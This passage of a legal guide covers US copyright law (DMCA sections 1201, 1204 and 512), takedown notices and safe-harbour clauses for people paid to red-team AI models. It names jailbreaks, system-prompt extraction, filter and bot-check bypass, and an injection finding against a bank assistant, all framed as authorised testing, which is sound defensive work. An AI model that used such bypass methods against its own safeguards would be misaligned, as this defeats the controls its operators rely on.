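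The court can also issue an injunction, make the losing side pay legal fees, and impound equipment that it reasonably believes was used in a violation. It can impound the equipment while the case is pending, so a testing firm could lose the use of its machines before the court decides whether the firm did anything wrong.

Section 1204 makes some violations crimes. A prosecutor has to prove that the person acted wilfully and "for purposes of commercial advantage or private financial gain". The maximum penalty for a first offence is a $500,000 fine and five years in prison, and both maximums double for later offences.

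The financial-gain condition may reach paid testers. A tester could argue that the client pays for the report, not the circumvention, but relying on that distinction would be risky. Lack of wilfulness would probably be a stronger defence, since someone with a signed contract can say they believed the work was lawful. Section 1204 exempts nonprofit educational institutions, but that exemption is for institutions and may not cover an academic who takes a private testing job.

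A company cannot waive a criminal charge, but if the copyright owner authorises the circumvention, the prosecutor cannot prove a required element of the offence. This is the best reason for a paid tester to insist on authorisation as well as a promise not to sue.

### How GitHub and disclose.io word the promise

The code-hosting company GitHub publishes a legal safe harbour for its bug bounty programme, with two sentences on the DMCA. In one, GitHub grants authority by stating that it considers research consistent with its policy to be "authorized" conduct under the CFAA, the DMCA and other computer-use laws. "Consider" is slightly weaker than "authorise", because it expresses GitHub's opinion of the conduct instead of plainly giving permission. A court would probably treat it as permission, since GitHub published the policy to encourage such research, but a contract can avoid the argument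 by using "authorise".

The next sentence is a waiver, and each phrase sets a limit:

- **"any potential DMCA claim"** includes claims that have not arisen yet.
- **"against you"** protects the researcher but may not protect an employer or a colleague who helped.
- **"for circumventing"** covers the act of getting past a control. It does not mention making or sharing tools, or takedown notices.
- **"the technological measures we have used"** covers GitHub's own controls. A control run by another company falls outside it, and "have used" leaves some doubt about controls that GitHub adds later.

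The sentence limits the waiver to controls that protect applications within the programme's scope. A researcher who found a route from one of those applications into a GitHub product outside that scope would need to ask GitHub before following it.

disclose.io's template, *Safe Harbor*, also uses two forms. It describes the research as "authorized concerning any relevant anti-circumvention laws" and adds that "we will not bring a claim against you for circumvention of technology controls". The first phrase is broader than GitHub's because it is not tied to a US statute, which helps a researcher in a country with its own anti-circumvention law. The second is a covenant, and it is narrower than the template's promise about hacking laws. There, the organisation undertakes not to "initiate or support" legal action, whereas for circumvention it promises only not to bring a claim. Read literally,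 it could still help another company with a circumvention suit.

"Technology controls" is broad enough to include a filter or a rate limit, though it is not the statute's term. The template later restricts the whole promise to legal claims that the organisation controls. Neither text mentions AI models, testers' tools or a future owner of the business.

### A clause for an AI test

A contract for an AI test can fill those gaps. In the version below, "the Company" is whichever business signs it. In the bank example, OpenAI and the bank would each sign a copy covering what it owns or operates.

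> (1) The Company authorises the Tester to decrypt, avoid, bypass, remove, deactivate or impair any technological measure that protects the Covered Systems, in order to carry out the Tests. It gives this authority as owner of the copyright in its works and as owner or operator of its computers. (2) "Covered Systems" means the model versions listed in Schedule A, together with their filters, system prompts and other hidden instructions, safety training, log-in systems, rate limits and bot checks. It includes model weights only where Schedule A lists them. (3) "Tests" means the tests described in the Statement of Work, including tests for security flaws, bias, and harmful, false or private output. (4) The Tester may make and use software, prompts and data for the Tests, and may share them with its staff, its approved subcontractors and the Company. (5) The Company will not bring, fund or support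 a claim under 17 U.S.C. § 1201, or any similar law, over conduct that this clause permits. This promise protects the Tester, its staff and its approved subcontractors, and continues after the contract ends. (6) The Company makes these promises for itself and for the affiliates listed in Schedule B, and warrants that it may bind them. Before transferring a Covered System or the copyright in it, the Company will obtain the new owner's written agreement to this clause. (7) The Company may withdraw its authority by written notice. Withdrawal does not affect anything the Tester did before receiving the notice. (8) Nothing in this clause is an admission that any Test involves circumvention.

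Paragraph 1 uses the statute's verbs to avoid a dispute over whether "testing" a filter includes disabling it. It mentions both of the Company's roles because section 1201(a)(3) requires the copyright owner's authority, while the exemptions can depend on permission from the computer's owner or operator.

The weights need separate treatment because they may be the provider's most valuable secret. Most tests of a hosted model do not need them, so a provider has good reason to leave them off the schedule. If the test is meant to find out whether an intruder could steal them, the schedule can let the testers show that they can reach the file but require them to stop before copying it. Permission to bypass a control does not include permission to copy what it protects, so a tester who downloaded the weights could still face claims for copyright infringement or trade-secret theft.

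Paragraph 4 is included because section 1201 also prohibits making or supplying certain tools. In Reddit's case, the court treated SerpApi as the supplier of a tool and Perplexity as a user of it, and let claims against both go forward. A testing firm may be both supplier and user if its engineers write software to generate jailbreak prompts and its testers run it. The clause does not let the firm publish the software or use it on another client's product, because the Company can authorise attacks only on its own systems.

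Tools are also the reason the clause needs the covenant in paragraph 5. Section 1201(b) prohibits tools for defeating measures that protect a copyright owner's rights, such as a limit on copying. Its definition of circumvention leaves out the words "without the authority of the copyright owner", so a grant of authority may not defeat a claim under that part of the statute. A covenant not to bring the claim would stop at least the company that made it. Reddit's claim under section 1201(b) failed because SearchGuard controlled access but did not restrict what people did with the content afterwards, whereas some AI filters may do both.

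Ownership can change during or after a test, as it did when Doximity bought Pathway during the OpenEvidence litigation. A buyer of the whole company normally takes on its contracts, but a buyer of only the model may not be bound by a promise it never made, so paragraph 6 requires the seller to get the buyer's agreement. If the seller fails to do so, the tester has a claim against the seller but perhaps no defence against the buyer. Similarly, a parent company's signature does not automatically bind a subsidiary that owns the copyright.

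The clause contains no release, since no testing has happened yet when the parties sign it. When the client accepts the final report, they can add a release that covers the tests it describes. This is useful if the testers went slightly outside the scope and told the client, because the original authorization would not cover those acts.

### Whether the waiver is necessary

A provider's lawyer might object that the clause is unnecessary because the Copyright Office has already dismissed the problem. Perlmutter found in 2024 that ordinary prompting, including most jailbreaks, did not appear to be circumvention. If she was right, the tester is asking the company to give up a claim it never had. The request could even do harm if a court took it as a sign that people in the field regard prompting as circumvention. Perlmutter had a similar worry about granting an exemption. Paragraph 8 is meant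 to prevent a court from reading the request that way.

The usual reply is that the clause takes little effort to include and protects testers if a court adopts a reading of the law that is still in dispute. Perlmutter's finding does not bind courts, and NTIA disagreed with her about extracting system prompts. Companies have also brought circumvention claims. OpenEvidence's complaint against Pathway described the prompts as "designed to bypass the restrictions" on an AI system, and "bypass" is one of the verbs in the statutory definition of circumvention.

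Providers have since gained a new argument from Reddit's case. Perlmutter had reasoned that users need nothing special to get past a guardrail. The court rejected a similar argument from SerpApi and Perplexity, that SearchGuard could not control access to pages any human visitor could read. It compared SearchGuard to facial-recognition technology that unlocks a house for residents and keeps other visitors out. A provider could claim that its guardrail likewise lets some requests through and stops others.

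The comparison has weaknesses. SearchGuard distinguishes between kinds of visitor, whereas a guardrail may allow one question from a user and block the next. The search results also existed before anyone got past SearchGuard, whereas a model generates its answer only after it is jailbroken. And the court decided only that Reddit's claims were plausible enough to continue. Perlmutter's view of ordinary prompts remains the better one, but the ruling makes it less certain that a judge would dismiss a provider's claim early, before the tester has spent much on lawyers.

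The insurance argument also works financially. Suppose the clause costs $1,000 in lawyers' time, and a successful claim over 1,000 prompts would cost the tester the $200,000 minimum. The clause pays for itself if it removes a 1-in-200 chance of losing such a case, even before counting the cost of a defence. A hired tester with a cooperative client may well face a lower chance than that. The chance is higher if the work includes extracting system prompts, defeating bot checks or decrypting a model, the tasks for which Perlmutter's analysis is least reassuring.

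The clause does little for the tester if only the deployer signs it and the test targets the provider's model. If the provider will negotiate only one or two points, a tester who plans to send ordinary prompts should first ask for permission under the terms of use and a promise to keep the account open, since breach of terms and suspension are more likely problems than a circumvention claim. A tester who plans to break encryption or a log-in system should first ask for the grant of authority, and should not begin without it.

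## Takedown notices against published findings

Permission to bypass an access control protects a tester during the test but does little once the findings are online. If the findings reproduce copyrighted material, the copyright owner can send a takedown notice under section 512 of the DMCA.

### From notice to restoration

A host that receives a takedown notice removes the material without a judge's approval. If the person who posted it sends a counter-notice, the host restores the material after ten to fourteen business days unless the sender of the takedown notice goes to court. Section 512, as published on GovInfo, requires the copyright owner, or someone acting for the owner, to sign the notice, identify the copyrighted work and the material to remove, and state a good-faith belief that neither the owner nor the law authorises the use. In the counter-notice, the person who posted the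 material must state, under penalty of perjury, a good-faith belief that it was removed because of a mistake or misidentification. The host forwards the counter-notice to the sender of the takedown notice.

According to the U.S. Copyright Office, the sender of a takedown notice doesn't need a lawyer or a registered copyright, although the owner of a US work must register it before suing. A host may refuse a notice, but a host that complies keeps its protection from damages for its users' infringement. If it follows the counter-notice procedure, it is also not liable to the user for removing material in good faith.

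GitHub's *Developer policy update* explains that, after the US Supreme Court's March 2026 ruling in *Cox v. Sony*, hosts are not automatically liable for what users post without evidence that the hosts meant to encourage infringement or materially contributed to it. TorrentFreak's *GitHub Reports DMCA Takedown Record and Surging Anti-Circumvention Claims* predicts that GitHub will have more room to side with developers but will not fundamentally change its takedown policy.

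The delay in restoring a report may matter more to a tester than the final outcome. Suppose a company sends a notice on the Monday of a conference where the tester is presenting, and the website hosting the report removes it that day. If the tester sends a counter-notice on Tuesday, the report returns two weeks later at the earliest, even if the company never replies. Section 512 has no restoration procedure for a search engine that drops its link to the report.

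A counter-notice must also give the tester's name, address and telephone number, and accept the jurisdiction of a US federal court. This is a serious burden for someone who publishes under a pseudonym or lives abroad. A tester who doesn't file one may still be identified, because a copyright owner can ask a court clerk for a subpoena ordering the host to identify the poster. Repeated notices can also lead to the tester losing the hosting account, since hosts must have a policy of closing the accounts of repeat infringers.

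Few people contest takedown notices. GitHub processed more than 2,000 in 2024, and senders retracted or users contested only 41, according to TorrentFreak's *DMCA Notices Took Down 31,151 GitHub Projects Last Year*. Many of the rest may have been justified, but the legal scholar Loren (2011) argued that most hosts' practices made counter-notices hard to use, so a low number of disputes is weak evidence that the notices were sound.

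### Liability for a false notice

Under section 512(f), a person who "knowingly materially misrepresents" that material infringes copyright is liable for the resulting damages, including lawyers' fees. Loren found that few people had brought such claims. The word "knowingly" is the main difficulty, as three leading cases show.

The best precedent for a tester is a 2004 case against Diebold, a voting machine maker that had sent takedown notices over leaked staff emails, some of which discussed technical faults in its machines. A federal court in California held that Diebold had knowingly misrepresented that the emails about faults infringed its copyright, and the company paid $125,000. Later that year, in *Rossi v. MPAA*, the Ninth Circuit held that a sender who sincerely believes the material infringes is not liable, even if that belief is unreasonable. The same court ruled in *Lenz v. Universal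 Music* in 2015 that senders must consider fair use before sending a notice, but that a sender who does so and honestly reaches the wrong answer is not liable.

A tester therefore needs evidence of what the sender believed. Even then, the damages may be small, because having a free report offline for two weeks rarely costs its author much money.

### What a test report might reproduce

The risk depends on what the tester publishes.

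| Published material | Who might own the copyright | Strength of an infringement claim |
|---|---|---|
| Short extract from a system prompt | Deployer or provider | Weak; probably fair use |
| Complete system prompt | Deployer or provider | Stronger, if the text is original enough for copyright |
| Leaked or decompiled code | The company that wrote it | Strong for a whole copy, weaker for a few lines |
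| Long model output | Often nobody; possibly the author of a text the model memorised | Weak for the provider, possibly strong for that author |
| The tester's own test tool | Tester | Weak, unless the tool contains the company's code |

Fair use permits some copying without the owner's consent, for purposes such as criticism, news reporting and research. Courts weigh the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, the amount taken and the effect on the market. Suppose a bank's system prompt has 2,000 words, and a tester quotes the 60 that tell the assistant to steer customers away from complaining. The extract is 3% of the text, it supports a criticism, and nobody would buy the report as a substitute for the prompt. The tester has the better argument, although the bank could point out that the prompt was unpublished.

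No fixed percentage is safe, though, and publishing the other 1,940 words would be much harder to justify if the criticism did not need them. Fair use also doesn't prevent anyone from sending a notice. A tester can argue fair use in court, but the host has to decide within days or hours, usually without hearing from the tester.

A host may do little to check a takedown notice before acting on it. Under its *DMCA Takedown Policy*, GitHub checks whether a notice meets the minimum legal requirements and leaves the merits of the claim to the parties. If the sender objects to only part of a repository (a project's folder of files), the user gets about one business day to change it. If the sender claims that the whole repository infringes, GitHub disables it without first giving the user time to make changes.

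GitHub treats claims about circumvention tools differently from ordinary takedown notices. Technical and legal experts examine each claim, GitHub tries to contact the developer before removing anything, and it leaves the project up if it cannot decide. A tester's jailbreak software may therefore be safer on GitHub than a report containing a disputed page of code. Other hosts may not take the same care. TorrentFreak reports that GitHub received 645 circumvention claims in 2025, compared with 2,661 ordinary takedown notices that affected 47,228 repositories.

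### Anthropic's notices over Claude Code

Some of the best-documented takedown notices from an AI company concern Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. Much of Claude Code is ordinary software that connects the Claude model to a user's files and tools. Anthropic sent notices over copies of that software in March 2025 and in 2026.

The first notice of March 2025 targeted the repository dnakov/claude-code. GitHub (2025) applied it to a network of 438 repositories because Anthropic's representative alleged that most of the copies infringed to the same extent as the original. The representative had reviewed only a "representative number" of them, which GitHub's rules allow for networks of more than 100. One repository on the list was named "analysis_claude_code". The name does not prove that it contained research, but any analysis stored beside a full copy of the code would have been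 taken down with it.

Anthropic's second notice, which GitHub (2025) applied to 15 repositories, concerned code reused in a coding assistant called OpenAGI, not a published test. OpenAGI's developer had written that it used code extracted from the Claude Code package, with the login requirement removed.

The 2026 notices followed Anthropic's accidental release of its own source code. On 31 March, Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026) quoted the company blaming human error in packaging a release, "not a security breach". Fortune (2026) reported that the leak did not include the model's weights. People quickly copied the code to GitHub, which disabled about 8,100 repositories in response to Anthropic's removal request.

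Many of those repositories were legitimate copies of material Anthropic had published itself. *The Claude Code leak that spurred 8,100 DMCA takedown notices* (Jenkins, 2026) reports that within hours Anthropic narrowed the request to one repository and 96 copies, about 1% of the original number. PiunikaWeb (2026) describes a developer known as Theo, whose copy contained no leaked code, only a proposed edit to an instruction file. Anthropic said the overreach was unintentional.

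These notices were aimed at copied code, and none is known to have targeted a report on a model's flaws. They are good evidence that an AI company will use section 512 on a large scale, and that a bulk notice can affect people who copied nothing secret, but they do little to show that Anthropic uses section 512 to silence testers.

Similar accidents happen outside AI. Techdirt's *Take-Two’s Leak Burying DMCA Attempts Snared GameStop & Gaming Journalist* (2026) recounts how the games company Take-Two's notices against leaks of *Grand Theft Auto 6* also affected a journalist. Other removals are deliberate. Techdirt's *Someone Filed a Bogus DMCA Notice to Kill a Story* (2026) describes a false notice that briefly removed an article about a search-marketing firm.

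Anthropic's copyright in Claude Code may be open to challenge. Jenkins cites reports that Claude Code wrote about 90% of its own code, and the Copyright Office refuses protection where a machine determined the creative elements. A system prompt drafted by a model could raise the same doubt. That doubt would help a tester in court, but a host is unlikely to investigate who wrote the text.

### Why the usual waiver does not help

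The published waivers discussed earlier cover claims for "circumventing" technological measures. The sender of an ordinary takedown notice alleges that someone copied a work, regardless of how that person obtained it. Anthropic answered "No" in both of its March 2025 notices to GitHub's question about whether technological measures control access to the content, so a waiver of circumvention claims would not have affected either notice.

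Broader wording elsewhere in a policy may help a little. GitHub's own bug bounty policy describes "vulnerability disclosure activities" that follow its rules as authorised under the DMCA. A researcher could argue that GitHub cannot then honestly state that it believes the resulting report is unauthorised. But the policy does not specify how much code or text the report may reproduce, so the researcher would have to rely on an inference, whereas an express promise could settle the point.

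### A promise not to send notices

In the clause below, "the Company" is again whichever business signs. Schedule C contains the agreed disclosure terms.

> (1) The Company will not send a notice under 17 U.S.C. § 512, or any other demand to remove or delist material, against a Permitted Publication, and will not ask or help anyone else to do so. (2) A "Permitted Publication" is a report, talk, dataset or test tool that the Tester publishes in accordance with Schedule C. (3) The Tester and its hosts may reproduce extracts from the Company's system prompts, code and other text that are reasonably necessary to explain or verify a finding. (4) This clause does not protect the publication of model weights, personal data, working passwords or keys, or a complete or nearly complete copy of a program's source code. (5) If the Company believes a publication contains material excluded by (4), it will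 identify the passage to the Tester and allow two business days for its removal. It may act immediately if the delay would put people or systems at risk. Any demand will cover only the excluded material. (6) If the Company breaches this clause, it will retract the demand within one business day of the Tester's request and pay the Tester's reasonable costs.

Paragraph 1 covers requests made through other people because companies often hire agents to find and report copies. GitHub reports that it receives thousands of automated, incomplete or inaccurate notices. A company that signs the clause should give its agent the report's address before publication, since a program searching for the company's code may otherwise flag the report.

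Paragraph 3 gives the tester permission to copy as well as a promise not to complain. The sender of a takedown notice must state a good-faith belief that the owner has not authorised the use. Signed permission makes that statement hard to defend and gives the tester evidence that the sender knew it was false, as section 512(f) requires.

Weights and complete source code are excepted because they let other people run or rebuild the product, and a tester can usually prove a flaw without releasing either. Personal data is excepted because paragraph 1 also covers removal requests unrelated to copyright, and the company may need to make one to protect a customer. A complete system prompt is a harder case. The clause permits publishing it only if the finding needs the full text, so the parties should settle whether it does before publication.

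The limit in paragraph 5 matters because a narrow complaint can have wide effects. In late 2026, a notice about four files in a gaming tool affected more than 100,000 repositories, according to Van der Sar's *Takedown Notice Hits 102,000 Wand-Enhancer Repositories on GitHub*.

### Confidentiality and publication terms

A company's promise not to send takedown notices against a Permitted Publication is worthless if the rest of the contract forbids publication. A typical non-disclosure agreement treats every finding as the company's confidential information, with no end date. No report would then count as a Permitted Publication, so the company could ban any report without breaking its promise.

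Schedule C therefore has to state when testers may publish. Suppose testers deliver their findings to a bank on 1 March, and the contract allows publication after 90 days, on 30 May. They send the bank a draft by 9 May, and the bank has until 23 May to correct errors and identify excluded material. If it does not reply, they may publish. The bank can ask for more time to repair a dangerous flaw, but the contract should cap the extension so that repeated requests cannot delay the report indefinitely.

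The contract should also state that Schedule C overrides the confidentiality clause for anything the schedule allows the tester to publish. Otherwise, the bank could sue for breach of confidence without trying to have the report taken down. It could also bring a trade-secret claim over the quoted prompt, as OpenEvidence did against Pathway. Material that Schedule C does not release, such as customer records and network diagrams, stays confidential.

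### Why a company may refuse a broader promise

A company has good reasons not to promise that it will never send a takedown notice against anyone doing research, though some testers would prefer that promise. Someone who posted all of Claude Code could call it research, and the company would then have to prove otherwise in court while the copies spread. A notice can work within hours and costs almost nothing. If the company has licensed part of its code from a supplier, it may also have promised to protect that code. Giving up takedowns entirely could weaken a trade-secret claim, which requires reasonable measures to keep information secret.

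Those reasons are much weaker objections to the narrower promise, because the company has agreed the disclosure terms, seen the draft and kept its right to act against the most damaging material. If it still refuses, the tester can reduce the risk of a takedown by quoting only the lines that prove the finding and describing any other code in their own words, since copyright does not protect the way a program works. On GitHub, it is safer to keep disputed extracts in a separate repository from the report, because GitHub cannot disable a single file and a successful notice against one extract could take the whole report offline.

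## What a safe-harbour clause promises

A waiver of circumvention claims and a promise about takedown notices deal with the DMCA. A safe-harbour clause also deals with computer-fraud claims and breach of the terms of use. Most versions contain a definition of good faith, a statement that the testing is authorised, a promise not to sue or report the tester, an exemption from the terms of use, some help if another company sues, and a list of what the tester must do in return. Companies word these parts differently, and one phrase can leave a whole class of AI tests unprotected.

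### Seven companies in 2024

In early 2024 Longpre and colleagues compared the policies of seven AI companies. They checked whether each company published a usage policy, ran a programme for outside researchers, paid for reports of security flaws, and gave access to more than the model's answers. They also checked whether it offered a legal safe harbour, explained how it enforced its rules, gave reasons for individual decisions, and allowed appeals.

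All seven companies that Longpre and colleagues reviewed had published a usage policy. None offered a full safe harbour, by which they meant legal protection for research into model flaws beyond security.

| Company | Safe harbour in early 2024 | Explained its enforcement | Gave users reasons | Allowed appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Security and some model-safety research | Yes | No | Yes |
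| Anthropic | Security only | Yes | No | No |
| Meta | Security only | No | No | No |
| Cohere | Allowed stress testing, without an explicit legal promise | No | No | No |
| Google | None | No | In part | No |
| Inflection | None | No | In part | Yes |
| Midjourney | None | No | No | Yes |

The entry for Google is uncertain because elsewhere in the paper Longpre and colleagues list Google among companies with bug bounties "and even safe harbors".

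The paper's evidence on how these policies affected researchers is weaker, because it comes from informal discussions among its authors and their colleagues. All of them, as they acknowledge, had chosen to do this research, so the discussions left out anyone the risk had deterred. Researchers described testing milder attacks instead of dangerous ones, studying text instead of images, and showing their findings only to close contacts. In a talk later that year, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming*, Longpre (2024) added that some feared losing job opportunities at the companies they tested.

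The legal safe harbour that Longpre and colleagues proposed takes most of its wording from software security. The company would treat the research as authorised under the CFAA, give up DMCA claims over circumvention, waive conflicting terms of use for the research only, and confirm the researcher's good faith if someone else sued. The main change was that the scope would include any model behaviour the usage policy forbids. Longpre and colleagues also wanted companies to give up the sole right to decide who had acted in good faith, and called this the most important condition.

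By 2026 companies had made only partial progress. HackerOne had published a standard safe-harbour text for AI research that any of its customers could adopt. Anthropic had opened a bug bounty, but it excluded jailbreaks, and Anthropic still kept the sole right to judge good faith. OpenAI had started paying for some safety flaws that are not security flaws. The 2024 finding on Google may be out of date, so the current rules of Google's bug programme are a better guide for anyone planning to test Gemini.

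### Five texts side by side

HackerOne announced its *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement* in January 2026. Its older *Gold Standard Safe Harbor Statement* covers security research. The table compares both statements with the policies of GitHub and IBM and with the rules of Anthropic's bug bounty as they stood in May 2026.

| Text | Flaws it covers | Who judges good faith | Authorises the testing | Promises not to report the tester | Exempts the tester from terms of use |
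|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HackerOne, AI research | Flaws, vulnerabilities and unintended outcomes | Not stated | Yes | Yes | Yes, "on a limited basis" |
| HackerOne, security | Security | Not stated | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| GitHub | Security | GitHub | Yes | Yes | Yes, for the research only |
| IBM | Security | Not stated | Yes | Not mentioned | Yes |
| Anthropic | Security | Anthropic | No | Not mentioned | No |

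HackerOne has a commercial interest in its two texts. It runs bounty programmes for a fee, sells AI red teaming, and offers the AI text to its customers. In its launch announcement, it promised those customers "higher-quality testing and stronger outcomes". It also tells companies that researchers may come to favour programmes that display its safe-harbour badge. This commercial interest is a reason to discount HackerOne's claims about the effects of its wording, but readers can judge the wording for themselves.

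### Which research counts

The older HackerOne text protects people who access a computer "solely" to test, investigate or correct a security flaw. HackerOne made three changes in the AI text that help AI testers. It dropped "solely", so someone who looks for both bias and security flaws is no longer limited to one purpose. It replaced "accessing a computer" with "accessing or using an AI system", which clearly covers someone who only types prompts. It also added "unintended outcome", which covers a racist answer even if nobody would call it a vulnerability. In its guidance to companies, HackerOne confirms that the text covers attempts to get past a model's safety measures.

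The word "unintended" could still cause a dispute. In the earlier example, the bank intended its system prompt to steer customers away from complaining. A tester who exposed this would have to argue that it was a "potential flaw", and the bank might reply that the assistant had worked as designed. A contract can avoid this dispute by listing the behaviours under test, whether or not the company intended them.

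The AI text also allows a narrower use of findings than the older security text. The security text lets a researcher use them to improve the safety of a whole class of products, while the AI text requires that they primarily promote the security or safety of the tested system or the people who use it. Suppose a bank's staff use an assistant to screen loan applications, and a tester finds that it marks down applicants from certain districts. The harm falls on the applicants, who are not users of the system. A court would probably accept that fairer screening makes the system safer, but wording that included everyone the system affects would settle the point.

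HackerOne explains that adopting the text also doesn't change a programme's scope. A company could display the AI badge while opening only its website and payment pages to testing, so the tester should check that the list of systems in scope includes the model or assistant.

Anthropic takes a narrower approach. Its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* excludes "red-teaming, adversarial testing of our models" and problems with the content of answers. Its bug bounty rules put jailbreaks, harmful content and false answers out of scope. Anthropic still invites people to email reports of such problems, and its *Public Vulnerability Reporting* page has a form for jailbreaks that reliably extract information about biological threats. An invitation to report would help a tester show good faith in a dispute, but it is not a promise not to sue.

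OpenAI's bug bounty rules on Bugcrowd, as they stood in 2024, excluded jailbreaks and offensive answers from rewards because OpenAI considered these issues a poor fit for a programme built around separate, fixable bugs. The same rules extended safe-harbour protection to "model issues research" that followed the policy, so a tester could have legal protection for a jailbreak without being paid for it. OpenAI's current disclosure page contains no safe-harbour wording, so a tester who wants to rely on the promise should first save a copy of the bounty page.

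In March 2026, OpenAI opened a second bounty for safety flaws that don't meet its definition of a security vulnerability (OpenAI, 2026). It pays, for example, when planted text makes an OpenAI agent leak a user's data, provided the attack works at least half the time. The bank assistant in the earlier example followed hidden instructions in 6% of attempts, so an OpenAI product with the same failure rate would not qualify. That threshold makes sense for deciding whom to pay, but it would be a bad condition for legal protection because a tester cannot know the failure rate before running the test. The announcement contains no legal promise, so a tester shouldn't assume that a bounty for a type of flaw includes legal protection.

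### Who decides whether the tester acted in good faith

GitHub reserves "the sole right" to decide whether someone broke its policy accidentally or in good faith, and says that asking it first counts heavily in the researcher's favour. Anthropic will generally presume good faith if the researcher follows its rules, but keeps "final and sole discretion". Longpre and colleagues objected in 2024 to nearly identical wording from Anthropic and Meta.

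The company can argue that it should decide whether a tester acted in good faith. It can see its own logs, knows what damage the test did, and may have to act within hours. If it had to prove bad faith to an outsider before acting, it might not offer a safe harbour at all.

The company that decides whether the tester followed the rules is also the other party to the dispute, and an embarrassing finding gives it a reason to conclude that the tester broke one. A court might require the company to use its discretion honestly, but the tester would then have to prove dishonesty, which is much harder than proving compliance with a list of conditions.

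In its guidance to companies, HackerOne rejects one-sided decisions about whether a researcher's conduct met the definition. It advises the company and the researcher to try to agree, and to look to accepted research practice if they can't. But the statement that companies adopt doesn't specify who decides. If the company has not reserved the decision elsewhere, a court would presumably make it.

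Some companies have reserved the role of judge for themselves in a separate document. HackerOne's records marked Anthropic's disclosure programme, which closed in May 2026, as protected by the Gold Standard text, but Anthropic's own policy for the programme made Anthropic the sole judge. A researcher who relied on HackerOne's marking would have had two conflicting texts and no rule for which prevailed.

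A paid contract can improve on both models. The parties can define good faith using recorded facts, such as the accounts used, the systems tested and the date of the report. They can also name an independent expert to give a quick opinion if they disagree, while the company keeps the power to pause the test.

### Authorisation and the promise not to sue or report

A statement that testing is authorised gives the tester an answer to a CFAA claim. Anthropic's bounty rules have no such statement. Anthropic promises only to "not pursue any legal action", subject to its own legal obligations. Its rules also require researchers to comply with all applicable laws. Access that the company has not authorised might be unlawful, so a researcher could lose the safe harbour for the same reason they may need it.

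Authorisation may also help the company under privacy laws, which often require an organisation to report a data breach. A tester who sees another customer's letter may have caused what looks like one. HackerOne suggests that clear authorisation may help distinguish research from a reportable breach under some of those laws. IBM declares that good-faith research "shall not be considered a data breach". IBM can take that view in its own dealings with a researcher, but a privacy regulator would apply the statute.

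The promise not to report the tester matters because a complaint can bring in the police even if the company never sues. disclose.io's archive, *Research Threats*, includes a case involving FreeHour, the maker of a student timetable app. Four students told the company about flaws in the app, gave it 90 days to fix them, and asked whether they qualified for a reward. FreeHour saw the request and the deadline as a possible threat and, on legal advice, went to the police, who searched the homes of three of the students. The archive openly favours researchers, but its account includes the company's explanation.

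HackerOne and GitHub promise not to report good-faith research. GitHub's promise also covers accidental breaches of its policy, which is valuable in AI testing because testers cannot fully predict what the model will do. IBM promises not to "recommend or pursue legal action", and a researcher could argue that reporting a crime amounts to recommending legal action. Including the word "report" in the clause would be safer.

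A dispute between Microsoft and a security researcher in May 2026 shows how much a company's public statements can matter. According to *Research Threats*, someone using the name Nightmare Eclipse published unpatched Windows flaws and code for exploiting them. Microsoft objected that the researcher had not followed its disclosure process, and its statement mentioned its Digital Crimes Unit and possible cooperation with law enforcement. Many security researchers read this as a threat. Microsoft later said it did not intend to take legal action solely over legitimate research, but this left open what it counted as legitimate. Publishing working attack code before a fix would break the disclosure conditions in most of the texts compared here.

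The promises in HackerOne's AI text apply to research "reported to us while this program is active". A tester who sends 300 prompts and finds no flaw has nothing obvious to report, so on a literal reading those prompts are unprotected. In its own guidance, HackerOne warns against tying protection to the moment a researcher submits a report, because that leaves the earlier work in doubt. Until HackerOne changes the wording, the simple precaution is to send a short report even when a test finds nothing.

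### The exemption from terms of use

The waiver of restrictions in the ordinary terms may be the most useful part of the clause for testing a hosted model, because those terms forbid so many red-teaming methods. HackerOne's older text waives "any relevant restriction" that conflicts with good-faith security research. Its AI text exempts research from restrictions that would interfere with it, but only "on a limited basis", and HackerOne doesn't define the limit.

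A company might read those words as allowing it to decide case by case which restrictions to lift. A tester would read them as exempting only the research, as GitHub's equivalent does, with the terms still applying to everything else the tester does. The tester's reading is more natural, because an exemption the company could shrink at will would add almost nothing. A contract can remove the doubt by naming the terms it suspends, such as the bans on jailbreaking, automated requests and prompts about forbidden subjects.

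Under the AI text, likely signs of bad faith also include copying an AI system, or training on it, to build a competing product. That exclusion protects providers from the kind of conduct OpenEvidence alleged against its rivals. It could also exclude a legitimate tester whose employer sells AI models, so the employer should state in the contract how it will keep the results away from its product teams.

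### Help when someone else sues

HackerOne's older text and its AI text both commit the company that adopts them to make known that the tester did good-faith research if another company sues the tester. The older text sets no conditions, but under the AI text the tester has to ask, and the company need only disclose information it already has. IBM promises to make its authorisation known. None of these companies promises to pay the tester's legal costs, and GitHub expressly declines to.

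A bank's letter confirming that it authorised a test on certain dates would still help the tester by supporting their account of what happened, but it could not replace consent that a provider never gave.

GitHub also tries to prevent such suits. If a report affects another company's product, GitHub will pass on the technical content only after telling the researcher and getting that company's written promise not to take legal action over the report. It won't name the researcher without their written permission. These terms would suit an AI test in which a deployer needs to tell the model's provider about a jailbreak. But they would delay a fix if the provider refused to sign, because it would not receive the details it needs. Anthropic protects the researcher's name but reserves the right to share details of the flaw "as needed".

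### What the tester must do in return

Most of the duties in these texts are those of a security test. OpenAI's 2024 rules told researchers to use only their own accounts, avoid disrupting systems, and keep out of other people's data. Anyone who came across such data had to stop, report it and delete every copy. IBM allows an exploit only as far as needed to confirm a flaw, and forbids using it to move on to other systems.

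Some of these rules hinder AI testing. Anthropic tells researchers not to "retain any data" they collect and to avoid tools that generate a lot of traffic. Both rules are sensible for a test of a customer database, but a tester measuring how often an assistant fails must keep the transcripts and may need hundreds of attempts. IBM requires researchers to stop testing when they encounter anyone's proprietary information, which could include the first line of a hidden system prompt. A contract for testing AI should therefore specify how many requests the tester may send, what material they may keep, and which findings require them to stop immediately.

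Rules on publication vary even more. Suppose a tester reports a flaw on 1 March and the company releases a fix on 1 June.

- Longpre and colleagues suggest that researchers keep details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days from the report. The tester could publish on 30 May, before the fix.
- OpenAI, in its 2024 rules, aimed to authorise publication within 90 days, so also by 30 May. The tester still had to wait for that authorisation.
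- IBM recommends waiting at least 30 days after the fix, which gives 1 July, and defines for itself how long it may reasonably take over the fix.
- Anthropic supports publication in principle but requires its written confirmation first, with no deadline for giving it.

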